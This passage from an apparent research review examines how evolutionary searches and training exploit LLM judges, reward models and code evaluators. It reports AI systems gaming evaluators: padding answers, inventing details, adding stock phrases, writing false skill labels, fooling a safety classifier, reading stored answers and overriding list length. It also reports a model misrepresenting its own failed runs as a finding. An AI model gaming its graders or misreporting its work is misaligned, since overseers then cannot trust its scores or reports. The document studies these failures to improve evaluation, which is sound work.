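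Rewriting an answer to change one feature can change others. For example, a more confident version may also be shorter. The final tests used rewriting models from three companies and pooled the results. The method also can't reveal a feature that Claude and the reward model both overrate.

Even a large R(A) affects a search only if the candidates differ in A. Biases towards features that a single mutation can add or remove are therefore the most worrying, since a search will soon produce candidates with and without those features.

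### Length

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) tested language model judges on pairs of one good and one bad answer, before and after a larger model padded the bad answer to about twice its length. The padding raised the share of pairs in which LLaMA-3.1-8B chose the bad answer from 24.9% to 58.5%. For Mistral-7B, the share rose from 34.7% to 65.7%. Cutting the padded answers back to roughly their original length lowered these error rates to 24.6% and 29.9%. Both judges are small models from 2024.

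People sometimes prefer longer answers too, so a judge's bias is how much stronger its preference for length is than theirs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares the two using skew, a measure of how strongly preferences lean towards answers with a given feature. The skew towards length was 60.1% for reward models and 33.7% for people.

The preference for long answers has shrunk in newer reward models and sometimes reversed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. For each school mathematics question, they prepared an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a verbose correct one of about 477 words. An unbiased model would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often at either length. The DeBERTa model did no better than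 chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose it when it was long. Several of the newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

A search could also exploit the reverse bias, toward shorter answers, by cutting steps from a derivation until a wrong answer beats a longer correct one.

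Across a whole benchmark, reward and length had a correlation of 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model that Wang and colleagues also studied. Some of this correlation may be justified, because some questions need longer answers. A search compares candidates for the same task, where the correlation is weaker. When Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts, the absolute correlation within a prompt averaged 0.10 across the five models.

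That finding describes answers that nobody had yet selected for length, so it may understate the harm once a search does select for it. Padding is about the easiest change a language model can make, since it requires no understanding of what is wrong with a draft. Written criticism can also make drafts longer because it often lists what is missing.

### Formatting, polish and vocabulary

Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features on Skywork-V2-8B, including bold text, lists and emojis. The model favoured only bold text on 512 varied prompts, but it also strongly favoured lists on 64 prompts asking for how-to guides. The preference for lists may be partly sensible, since people like instructions in steps. But the result shows that an audit on mixed prompts can miss a preference that appears in one kind of task. This matters for evolutionary search, which usually works on a single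 task for its whole run.

Vocabulary has a larger measured effect. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the skew towards jargon was 47.5% for reward models and 20.9% for people. Reward models also had a skew of about 61% towards vague answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a program that proposes explanations for a reward model's choices and tests them on altered answers. From 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, it produced six suspected biases, including biases towards redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. The sample is small, so these findings are tentative.

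Replacing a draft's plain words with technical ones takes one rewrite and doesn't change its substance, but it may earn at least as many points as fixing a flawed argument, which takes much more work.

Polish can also outweigh a serious defect in a judge's score. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives examples from several months of running programs that automatically rewrite prompts for language models. This field report by one engineer is based on ten sets of 9 to 100 test cases each, nine on contracts and compliance and one on code quality. Most results come from single runs, and all the models belong to one unnamed family released in 2026.

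Only the code set has numerical scores from both the judge and the reference, so only it can show how generous a judge is. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge gave a service 4 for robustness even though it repeatedly reserved memory without releasing it and would eventually crash under load. The judge praised the code as idiomatic and conventionally named. A human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave an overall 4 to an interface component that never closed its event subscriptions, so its memory use would keep growing. The expert gave it 2.

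A third program had production passwords written into its code and silently discarded every error. It also got a 4, and the judge praised its error handling as defensive. Wahi points out that the judge had identified the relevant code but misjudged its value, so telling it to look more carefully wouldn't help.

Wahi chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such errors happen. Over all 54 code directories, the judge's scores with its original prompt were off by 0.67 points on average. That average is only partly a comparison with people, because senior engineers scored 15 of the directories and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39.

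In the contract cases, the judge also marked some good work as wrong. In one, an agent correctly identified an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal as the main violation, but the judge failed it for not mentioning a stray semicolon. In another, the judge rejected a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. A search can exploit this kind of error because the phrase is easy to add to a bad explanation, and Wahi later saw an optimizer add such phrases.

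### Confident tone and invented detail

Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and left the rest direct. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models significantly preferred the direct one, although the hedged one was more honest. When the correct answer had the hedge and the wrong one did not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

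They also tested whether the reward models favoured confidence where it was justified. They added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer, then checked whether the models preferred higher confidence on questions the models could answer themselves. The correlation between this preference and the ability to answer was 0.35 for Skywork-V2-8B, the best of the five, and about zero for the DeBERTa model. Newer models do better, but even the best still gives substantial credit for unjustified confidence.

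A writer can also express doubt as a number, which looks like expertise. *RewardExplainer* lists quantified uncertainty among the suspected biases of reward models, so they may penalize vague hedges and reward precise ones. Either edit takes only a few words, and a search could delete a hedge or invent a percentage without any new information about the question.

Invented facts are a more serious problem because they can make an answer more convincing and less true. Wang and colleagues asked about plausible events that had never happened and compared answers with and without false details that were not obviously wrong. For Skywork-V2-8B, R(A) was 2.52, while Claude preferred the version with false details in only 15.6% of pairs.

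To see how large 2.52 is, one can use the formula behind this type of reward model, known as Bradley–Terry. It converts a difference in reward into a probability that one answer is better:

P(a better than b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of a − reward of b))

A difference of 2.52 gives a probability of 93%. The reward model therefore scores a typical invented detail as a clear improvement, even though the right answer to these questions is that the event never happened.

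Language models readily invent details, so ordinary mutations in a search can produce them. If the generator has no access to sources, it can make up a quotation from an official much more easily than it can supply a real one. A judge without access to sources has little chance of telling the two apart.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy. For a judge, this means giving higher scores to answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model got right when the prompt contained no opinion, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often each model gave its highest reward to the user's suggestion.

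| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The figures in the first column should all be zero, since each model had already identified the right answer without help. Three of the four newer models are clearly better than the old one. The AllenAI model almost always agrees with a user who is right, but more than half the time it also agrees with a user who is wrong.

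A search can easily find a judge's bias towards the user's opinion because that opinion is usually in the prompt, which the generator reads every time it writes a candidate. Suppose someone asks for research proposals and mentions a favourite theory. Proposals that support the theory may score higher from the first generation, and their descendants will keep supporting it.

### Appeals to the judge

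A candidate can also contain text meant for the judge, such as a statement that the answer meets every requirement, praise for the reviewer's judgment, or an instruction to award full marks. A judge might resist a user's mistaken opinion and still believe a candidate's description of its own merits. The agreement rates in the table don't predict how a judge would respond to such text, because that test varied only the user's message.

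Wang and colleagues listed 17 suspected biases in the reward model Skywork-V2-8B, including preferences for an opening sentence that promises "objective analysis without personal or political bias" and for a false claim to have carried out a search. Both statements promote the answer to any reader without improving it. A reward model has no grading instructions to override, but a prompted judge reads its instructions and the candidate as one stretch of text, so a candidate could include text meant to override those instructions.

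Given the information that a language model will grade its work, a generator could produce such appeals without relying on a lucky mutation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is a user's impression, not an experiment, but it describes the ability that Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 lacked.

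### Order of presentation

Some judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Fein and colleagues found this bias in reward models, which score one text at a time, by moving the correct answer in multiple-choice questions between positions A and D. The results varied by 2 to 28% depending on the position, and every model had a statistically significant bias. The DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last option, while the newer models each favoured at least one position over others.

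When a search compares candidates in pairs, the program decides which one the judge sees first. If it decides at random, order acts like judge noise, and no candidate can inherit an advantage from it. But if the program always shows the current champion first, a judge that prefers the first position will favor the champion in every comparison. If the judge prefers the second position, the search replaces champions too readily and drifts.

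When a candidate contains a list, the generator controls the order of the items. If the judge gives too much weight to the last item, moving the best recommendation to the end raises the score, and offspring inherit that order.

### A judge's preference for its own output

Language models tend to overrate text that language models wrote. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) cites a study in which models ranked model-written answers above human ones more often than human evaluators did. According to the paper, there was limited evidence at the time that models prefer their own answers to those of other models.

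More recent evidence suggests that models' preference for their own work is real and persists as they become more capable. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more. By contrast, length bias and the preference for agreement with the user have both declined in newer reward models.

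Such a preference does harm when the model's work is worse than a person's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A model that favoured its own output over an employee's on such tasks would be choosing the weaker work.

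Fein and colleagues looked for a related effect in reward models. They took 4,800 existing answers and calculated how much probability each of ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families assigned to them, compared with the other nine. An answer to which Qwen assigns an unusually high probability is written in something like Qwen's style. The correlations between reward and style averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4 to 16% of the variance in the rankings. Some styles raised the reward and others lowered it. The newest reward models were as sensitive to style as the old one.

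These correlations don't come from pairs that differ only in style. If one model's typical answers are better, some of the effect is deserved.

A model used as both generator and judge may favour its own writing. This is less of a problem when all the candidates come from that model, because a bonus given equally to all of them does not change their ranking. It matters more when the population also contains human drafts or another model's work, which start at a disadvantage and may disappear within a generation or two. Even among the model's own drafts, selection would favour the ones more typical of it.

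Shared mistakes are probably a greater danger than the bonus. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra designed and ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If it had graded the report, the same misunderstanding could have led it to credit the finding.

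When the same model writes and judges, the errors it makes most readily as a writer are likely to be among those it misses as a judge. Its written criticism won't mention them, so the next version will probably contain them too. A different judge might notice the errors and lower the score. The two models in MADE, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-4o, are different but come from the same company, so they may miss some of the same errors.

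### Using a search to find unknown biases

Each test so far started from a bias that someone already suspected. Wang and colleagues also built an evolutionary search for biases that nobody had thought of. Its candidates are short descriptions of features, such as "Triple spaces between words", rather than answers.

A language model reads sampled answers with their rewards and suggests features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The prompt doesn't mention biases, so that the model won't just repeat well-known ones. After merging similar suggestions, the program measures R(A) and J(A) for each feature. It keeps the features closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of features for which no other is both more rewarded by the reward model and more disliked by Claude. A language model then writes variations of the features that were kept.

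The search covered 20 topics, and 17 suspected biases from seven of them passed the filters. In a final test on new prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and Claude. The strangest result was that Skywork-V2-8B often favours answers with redundant spaces. The search for this bias began with a typing error in one sampled answer.

| Step | Feature | R(A) | J(A) |
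|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than normal between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces in place of one | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two features lowered the reward, but they presumably survived because Claude disliked them so much, which counts in a feature's favour in this search. An ordinary search that selects by reward alone would tend to discard drafts with typing errors, so it would be less likely to reach triple spacing this way. Wang and colleagues make a similar point that a language model may never learn to exploit some of these biases in training, because the text involved is too far from what it normally writes. Invented details are much closer to its normal output.

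They also compared this evolutionary search with flat best-of-n, in which the language model proposes all the features in one round. For the same total number of proposals, five rounds found more, stronger and more varied biases than three rounds, and three rounds did better than one. Each setting ran only once, and only six topics produced any results, so the comparison is suggestive at most. It is consistent with the triple spaces, which took several rounds of variation to appear.

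*BiasScope* uses a similar loop for prompted language model judges. It starts with seven known biases. A larger model, called the teacher, rewrites wrong answers to appeal to one of them. When the judge chooses a rewritten answer, it has to explain its choice in more depth, and the teacher looks for new biases in the explanation. The program keeps a new bias if rewriting wrong answers to appeal to it increases the judge's errors on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 620 answer pairs in which one answer is objectively right and the other wrong. The new biases include overvaluing new or unusual information and preferring an exact match with the source text.

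The loop found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges. Rewriting the wrong answers to include these biases raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average, and by 11.1 points in mathematics, where the judges had been most accurate. The average is probably somewhat too high because of the optimizer's curse, since Lai and colleagues kept the biases that had raised errors on JudgeBench, then reported the rise on the same benchmark.

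Larger judges had fewer detectable biases. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the number fell from 48 for the smallest model to 19 for the largest of the three. But the average rise in errors grew from 4.5 to 10.1 points, because the smallest model's accuracy was already close to chance and couldn't fall much further. Having fewer biases doesn't make a judge safer against a search, because the search can succeed by exploiting just one.

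On a second benchmark, the rewritten answers raised two judges' errors by about 21 points, but by only 2 points after Lai and colleagues cut the answers to their original length. They take the remaining 2 points as evidence that the biases other than length are real. This estimate may be too low, because cutting a text also removes some of the sentences that trigger those biases.

Lai and colleagues then used ten biases found in the smallest judge to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten versions of each wrong answer in JudgeBench and kept only those that misled a larger model, Qwen3-32B, regardless of which answer came first. After human checks, 1,178 pairs remained. GPT-4o, the judge in MADE, chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Four of the five strong models they tested did no better than chance, while the best, Doubao-Seed-1.6,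 was wrong in 20.4%. Length can't explain much of this, because the new wrong answers were only 8.4% longer than the originals.

The benchmark contains only pairs that had already fooled a capable judge, so these rates don't apply to ordinary answers. But they do show that a weakness found with little compute in a 1.5-billion-parameter model can carry over to much larger models from other companies. An evolutionary search against one judge may therefore produce candidates that also mislead other judges.

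## Searches that learned to satisfy their evaluator

Several research groups have found that their evolutionary searches were exploiting the evaluator, usually while trying to build something else. The evaluators ranged from prompted language models to a few lines of code, and the evidence from exact measurements to one researcher's recollection.

### Stories with near-perfect scores

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, which describes the story search with the grid of genres and endings, reports one of the earliest human checks on a search that used only a language model's scores. The check covered opinion pieces about eating vegetables as well as the stories about a spy and a politician. After runs of 2,000 iterations, six people, drawn from the paper's co-authors and their colleagues, took part in a blind test of five texts from each of 28 experiments. Two people rated each text from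 1 to 5 for flow, plot, repetition and relevance, for 280 ratings in total.

The search judge scored quality from 0 to 1. Over most of that range, texts with higher scores also got higher human ratings, but this relationship disappeared among texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. Scores that high were common. When the researchers divided the scale into ranges with similar numbers of texts, the range from 0.995 to 1 held about as many as much wider ranges below it.

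The researchers suspect that the generator had found wording that the judge overrated, but other explanations would produce the same pattern. The top texts may have differed so little in quality that the noise in human ratings hid any relationship, since two people who read the same text disagreed by 0.9 points on average. Or the judge may have been almost certain that all the top texts were good, and tiny differences in its certainty at that level may mean nothing. Under any of these explanations, further selection among the top texts is useless, but it does harm only if the judge is rewarding something that makes the texts worse.

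The human ratings also allow a comparison between methods.

| Method | Average human rating |
|---|---|
| Fixed prompt with three hand-written examples, no search | 4.13 |
| Archive (MAP-Elites) | 3.90 |
| Quality-only search, which keeps the 100 highest-scoring texts | 3.53 |
| The same three examples in shuffled order, no search | 3.50 |
| Random search, which keeps every text | 3.30 |

The fixed prompt ranked first, although none of its texts served as an example for a later one. The paper also combines quality and variety in a single number. On this measure, the archive method was clearly better than every alternative when scored by the search judge, but tied with the fixed prompt, at 0.772 to 0.767, when rated by humans. The human version is much coarser because it uses five texts and three categories instead of the whole grid, but it does not support the large advantage found with the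 judge's scores.

One possible reason is that a person wrote every example in the fixed prompt. In the searches, texts the judge rated highly gradually replaced those examples, so anything the judge overrated became an example for later texts. This can't be the whole explanation, since just shuffling the hand-written examples lowered the rating to 3.50.

A side experiment in the same paper produced a more obvious exploit. The researchers replaced the language model judge with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They scored each candidate by its similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". Under this kind of scoring, a restatement of the task gets the highest marks, and the highest-scoring texts ended up closely resembling the phrase. Across four versions of the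 search, their average human ratings ranged from 1.3 to 2.3, compared with 1.7 to 4.3 for the matching versions with a language model judge. Each average covers only five texts, but the embedding version was rated lower in all four pairs.

### Puzzles with false descriptions

Tests on fixed answers had not shown whether a judge would accept a candidate's description of its own merits, but Dharna and colleagues recount a case in which one did. The search, called ACES, generated Python programming puzzles and sorted them by which of ten skills they required. One language model received a target combination of skills and wrote a puzzle with a solution. ACES ran the code to confirm that the solution worked. A second language model, the labeller, then read the code and identified the skills the puzzle required, which determined the puzzle's cell in a MAP-Elites archive.

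In one experiment, the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. The generator began to add a comment at the top of its code listing skills the puzzle supposedly required, such as tree traversal or string manipulation, even when the code was a simple script that used neither. The labeller then repeated those skills. Most of the cells filled up, so the archive appeared to hold a wide range of sophisticated puzzles when it held simple ones with false labels.

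The generator could have written false comments without any intention to deceive, though Dharna and colleagues describe it as lying. Its prompt named the target skills, and a language model would naturally write a comment listing them. A puzzle with such a comment was assigned to the intended cell, which accepted any working puzzle if it was empty. If stored puzzles served as examples in later prompts, as they do in many such searches, these comments would have spread.

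The code test worked throughout, since the solutions ran correctly. The exploit affected the one property that only a language model checked. Pourcel and colleagues, who built ACES, responded by hiding the comments from the labeller. The account does not give the number of mislabelled puzzles or explain how the team noticed them, so it shows that this exploit can occur but not how large its effect was.

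### A safety test that fooled its own classifier

Developers look for prompts that make language models give unsafe answers, so they can correct the weakness before someone abuses it. Rainbow Teaming, another project that Dharna and colleagues cover, automated part of this work with MAP-Elites. A test prompt's fitness was the probability, estimated by a separate classifier, that the target model's answer was unsafe.

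Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, said that the search found prompts that exposed weaknesses in the target model. It also found prompts that produced safe answers which the classifier labelled unsafe. These prompts scored well, so the search favoured them, and the archive filled with tests that did not work. Selection could not separate the two kinds of prompt because misleading the classifier raised fitness as much as misleading the target model.

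According to Samvelyan, both models made mistakes because the mutations had produced text unlike their training data. The image classifier that accepted unrecognizable pictures had failed in much the same way.

The team later replaced the classifier with a judge that compares answers. Samvelyan says the judge was more resistant to exploitation but gives no figures for either version, so readers can't calculate from this account how much of the archive was affected. The account is a first-hand recollection, and Samvelyan has no obvious reason to exaggerate the project's failures.

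### Better vocabulary, same contract review

Wahi measured an exploit of a prompted judge. The candidates were instructions for an agent that reviews contract clauses, rewritten by another language model, the optimizer. Each test case had three scores. The first two recorded whether the agent correctly decided that a clause broke the rules and whether it quoted the right words, and code could check both against a human reviewer's record. For the third, a language model judge decided whether the agent's explanation meant the same as the reviewer's.

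This judge heavily weighted certain standard terms. The optimizer changed the instructions so that the agent wrapped every explanation in a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not get more accurate at identifying defects.

According to Wahi, nothing in the earlier rewrites had pointed the optimizer towards the judge's preference. A single rewrite of the instructions affected every later explanation, so the change didn't need to build up over many generations.

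Wahi attributes the entire gain to camouflage, but this may go slightly too far. A judge of the same kind had failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so some of the new passes may have gone to explanations that already deserved to pass. Someone would have to reread the explanations to find out, because an agent can accurately find defects and still explain them badly. The exploit did damage in either case, because a weak explanation could now pass with the right vocabulary.

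The number of explanations was probably small too. None of the ten test suites has a size that could produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two figures presumably cover different numbers of explanations. They could be 3 out of 13 and 12 out of 15. Even with so few explanations, the change is too large to be ordinary variation between runs, which Wahi puts at about one case.

### A missing rubric, a wrong label and a set of stored answers

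A search can also exploit the programs and data around a judge. Wahi ran a second loop that evolved prompts for the judge itself. To bring the judge's code quality scores closer to a set of reference scores, the loop selected for a low mean absolute error, the average distance between the two.

In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose with no scores. The program that read its answers found no numbers and silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the search promoted the prompt that had no rubric.

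A constant score can beat a judge on mean absolute error because that metric does not measure whether the judge can tell good work from bad. Suppose experts give three programs 2, 3 and 4. A judge that gives them 3, 4 and 5 ranks them perfectly but has an error of 1, while a judge that gives everything a 3 has an error of 0.67. The first judge would be ideal for an evolutionary search in which only the ranking matters, and the second would be useless because it scores every program the same.

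Wahi credits a human audit with catching this, but elsewhere in the paper lists the same incident among 13 changes that automatic checks rejected or reversed. The list seems to include at least one failure that the checks did not originally stop.

Another fault was in the reference answers. The program that converted reviewers' feedback into labels recorded "no violation" whenever a particular piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer had described a violation. It therefore labeled an agreement compliant even though the mandatory tax clauses were missing. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as an error. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. After that, the agent matched the labels more often but did its job worse.

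A more capable judge would not have prevented this, because it would have had the same wrong label. The optimizer did nothing unusual either. When the labels are right, it should remove a rule that causes false alarms.

The most inflated scores came from some early runs in which the agents could read saved results that included the expected answers. On a suite of 47 contract cases, these runs scored 100%. The same instructions scored 68.1% (32 of 47) in a clean environment. Across six suites, every run with access to the saved results scored 100%, while clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

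The perfect score revealed the problem because one of the 47 cases had a wrong reference answer. That answer treated a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would conclude. The clean environment also removed all the agent's tools, so some of the 31.9-point gap may come from losing legitimate help. But that loss can't explain how the other runs passed the faulty case.

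A search can't use scores like these to select better instructions. If good and bad instructions both score 100%, it picks the survivors at random.

### When code does the scoring

Searches also exploit evaluators written in code, even though writing style and flattering comments don't sway these evaluators. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. One mathematician reported that a program had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length".

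Python allows this because a program can define its own type of object and choose what length that object returns to other code. If an evaluator uses that length to count the items in a solution, the candidate in effect sets its own score. The candidates could not change the evaluation function itself, as is always the case in AlphaEvolve.

Before each experiment, a language model had checked the setup for known loopholes. It caught many common ones, but new exploits still appeared during the searches. The mathematicians usually judged progress by looking at the mathematical objects a program produced, or at pictures of them, because the programs could be more than a thousand lines long. The study draws on interviews and messages for this topic and does not report how many experiments were affected.

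*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for a similar exploit. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a memory called the KV cache. An eviction policy saves space by deleting the entries that seem least important. The candidates were short programs that chose which entries to delete. Each program's fitness was a model's score, after the deletion, on RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks.

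Two of four runs produced policies that were supposed to delete 88% of the cache but scored 95.6, almost matching the model's 95.7 without any deletion. The researchers found this suspicious, checked which tokens the policies had kept, and saw that none had been deleted. Each program was meant to sort the tokens by importance and return only the top of the list, but a mutation had removed the few characters that cut the list short. The evaluator measured how well the model did on the tasks but did not check how many tokens were kept.

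With the cut restored, the policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best hand-designed policy from earlier work scored 70.6 in the same test. The exploit had therefore raised both scores above those of policies that did not use it and hidden a 41-point difference between the two.

Once the researchers suspected a problem, they proved it with a simple count and found the true scores after a small repair. There is no equally simple way to check whether a judge has overrated a story or an explanation.

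Other projects have had the same problem. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for faster ways to train a small language model, in which candidates could rewrite any part of the training program. Some raised their scores by changing the program's core scientific logic, so the evaluator now substitutes its own data and error formula. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that someone has to design the evaluator by hand and cover its corner cases.

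Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to improve prompts for testing a safety system. Their evaluator counted a missing response as a success, and some candidates scored well by preventing a response. Wahi's default score of 3 and default label of "no violation" were mistakes of the same kind. In all three cases, the code needed a default for missing values, and the default happened to help a bad candidate. Such defaults are easy to overlook because missing values are rare in ordinary use, but a search can make them common.

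Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect misuse. The search tried about 2,500 designs, and the best validation error fell sharply early on. The researchers believe much of this drop came from the search picking designs that got lucky, because a design's results depend partly on the random numbers used to start its training.

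However, they also had test data that the search never used. On those data, a weighted error rate fell from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53% for the final one. The improvement was real, though smaller than they had expected from the validation scores, and it took this separate test to show that the search had been worth running.

### Whether an archive protects a search

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single candidate with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, so that its offspring fill the population. An archive seems to offer some protection that an ordinary search lacks, because the candidate can occupy only one cell, so an overrated tragic romance does not displace an accurately scored horror story in another cell.

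A candidate that exploits the judge can still spread the exploit to other cells of the archive through its offspring. If a phrase impresses the judge in any genre, a variation that turns a romance containing it into a horror story will carry the phrase into a new cell and beat the honest story there. The archive slows this kind of exploit but doesn't stop it. It really protects only against exploits that work for one kind of candidate.

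The human ratings of the creative texts are the main evidence in favour of archives. Texts from the archive search averaged 3.90, against 3.53 for the quality-only search, but each average covers only 15 texts. If ratings within each method have a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of the difference is about 0.37, as large as the difference. Small changes to the archive method also affected ratings more than using an archive did. On the opinion pieces, average ratings for four versions of the method ranged from 1.7 to 4.3.

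ACES and Rainbow Teaming both used archives that filled with bad entries. In ACES, the archive itself rewarded false labels, because a false label could fill a cell and the search counted filled cells as progress.

The choice of categories can also lower quality even when every label is correct. When the story search sorted its candidates by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected what happened between the two characters.

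In the cache experiments, Poudel and colleagues ran a longer search of 1,500 iterations with 12 islands, which are separate populations that occasionally exchange members. Each island had its own MAP-Elites archive, arranged by program length and by how much each program's code differed from the others. At iteration 1,073, the best program did not exploit the scoring. It used the same three measures of importance as the researchers' own best policy and scored 90.7, within about half a point of it. The search did not retain this program. By iteration 1,264, a program from another lineage led with 95.6, and it was again one that returned every token.

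This time, the mutation had changed a part of the file that a comment marked as off limits. The software did not enforce the comment, and the prompt for the model that wrote the mutations did not mention it.

The arrangement of the archive probably did little to prevent the exploit from spreading. Removing a few characters hardly affects a program's length or its similarity to other code, so a copy with the exploit will usually fall in the same cell as the original and replace it because it scores higher. An archive could keep the two apart only if one of its axes measured something that the exploit changes, such as the number of tokens kept, and anyone who knew to measure that could reject the bad program directly.

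### How the exploits came to light

None of these exploits was discovered because a score fell. The cache policies and the contract agents with stored answers looked suspicious because their results were impossibly good. The exploit in the contract explanations showed up when a second measurement did not change with the first. In other cases, someone found the exploit by looking at the outputs.

The exploits were also easier than the tasks. Adding a comment is easier than writing a hard puzzle, producing a passage of standard terms is easier than improving the reasoning, and deleting a few characters is easier than designing a good eviction policy. A search doesn't have to be especially powerful to find changes like these, and several of these searches used modest models.

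The best measurements come from cases in which an objective test was available afterwards. A count of tokens and a clean rerun showed how inaccurate the scores for the cache policies and the stored answers were. The accounts of ACES and Rainbow Teaming include no measurement of true quality before or after the exploit. Wahi's figures show that the contract agent found no more defects, but not whether its explanations got better or worse. The creative texts are the only case here in which people rated the output of searches guided throughout by a language model judge, and those ratings are consistent with an exploit but do not prove one.

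These cases are also the ones that somebody noticed, so they are skewed towards large, crude exploits. A cache policy that kept all its tokens stood out because it matched the uncompressed model almost exactly. If it had kept only twice its allowance, its score might have been inflated by a few points, and the researchers would have had much less reason to inspect it.

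## Evolution compared with best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Most measurements of over-optimization, including the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, come from best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Like evolutionary search, both methods generate outputs, score them and favour the high scorers. The three methods differ in what they change between one scoring and the next, which affects the exploits they can reach and what happens to an exploit after the run ends.

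### What each method changes

Best-of-n changes nothing, so an exploit that the model would produce once in a million answers will almost never appear among a hundred.

An evolutionary search over texts leaves the model unchanged too, but it changes the parents shown in the prompt. After ten generations, it may produce a text that the model would almost never have written from the original instructions. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, ten generations of 100 candidates raise both expected quality and expected bias nearly eight times as much as a single best-of-n draw with the same 1,000 scorings. Evolution therefore isn't inherently worse at separating quality from bias. Because it raises both more per judge call, it also needs fewer calls to reach the late stage, where candidates hardly differ in quality.

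Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes a group of answers to each question, and the training program makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Because training covers many questions, it favours exploits that work on many of them, such as adding headings. An evolutionary search usually works on one task, so it can settle on an exploit that works only on that task.

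| Method | What changes | Uses written criticism | What keeps the text ordinary | Where an exploit ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Nothing | No | Every answer comes straight from the model | One answer |
| Evolution of texts | The population | Often | The model's writing habits, given the parents | The winning text and its relatives |
| Evolution of prompts | Instructions to a model | Often | The same habits | Every answer written under the winning prompt |
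| Reinforcement learning | Model weights | Rarely | Often a penalty for moving away from the original model | The trained model |
| Evolution strategies | Model weights | No | The small size of each random change | The trained model |

The penalty in reinforcement learning usually takes this form:

training reward = score − β × K

K is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original. The fitness formula in MADE has no divergence term, so only the generator's own tendencies keep its charts or answers from becoming strange.

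### The equation they share

A result from the biology of evolution describes how a feature spreads under any of these methods. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for reinforcement learning. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as whether it has headings, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

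change in average s = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. The first term is selection. Suppose four answers are equally likely, two of them have headings, and a training step multiplies the probability of those two by 1.2 and that of the other two by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of answers with headings rises from 50% to 60%.

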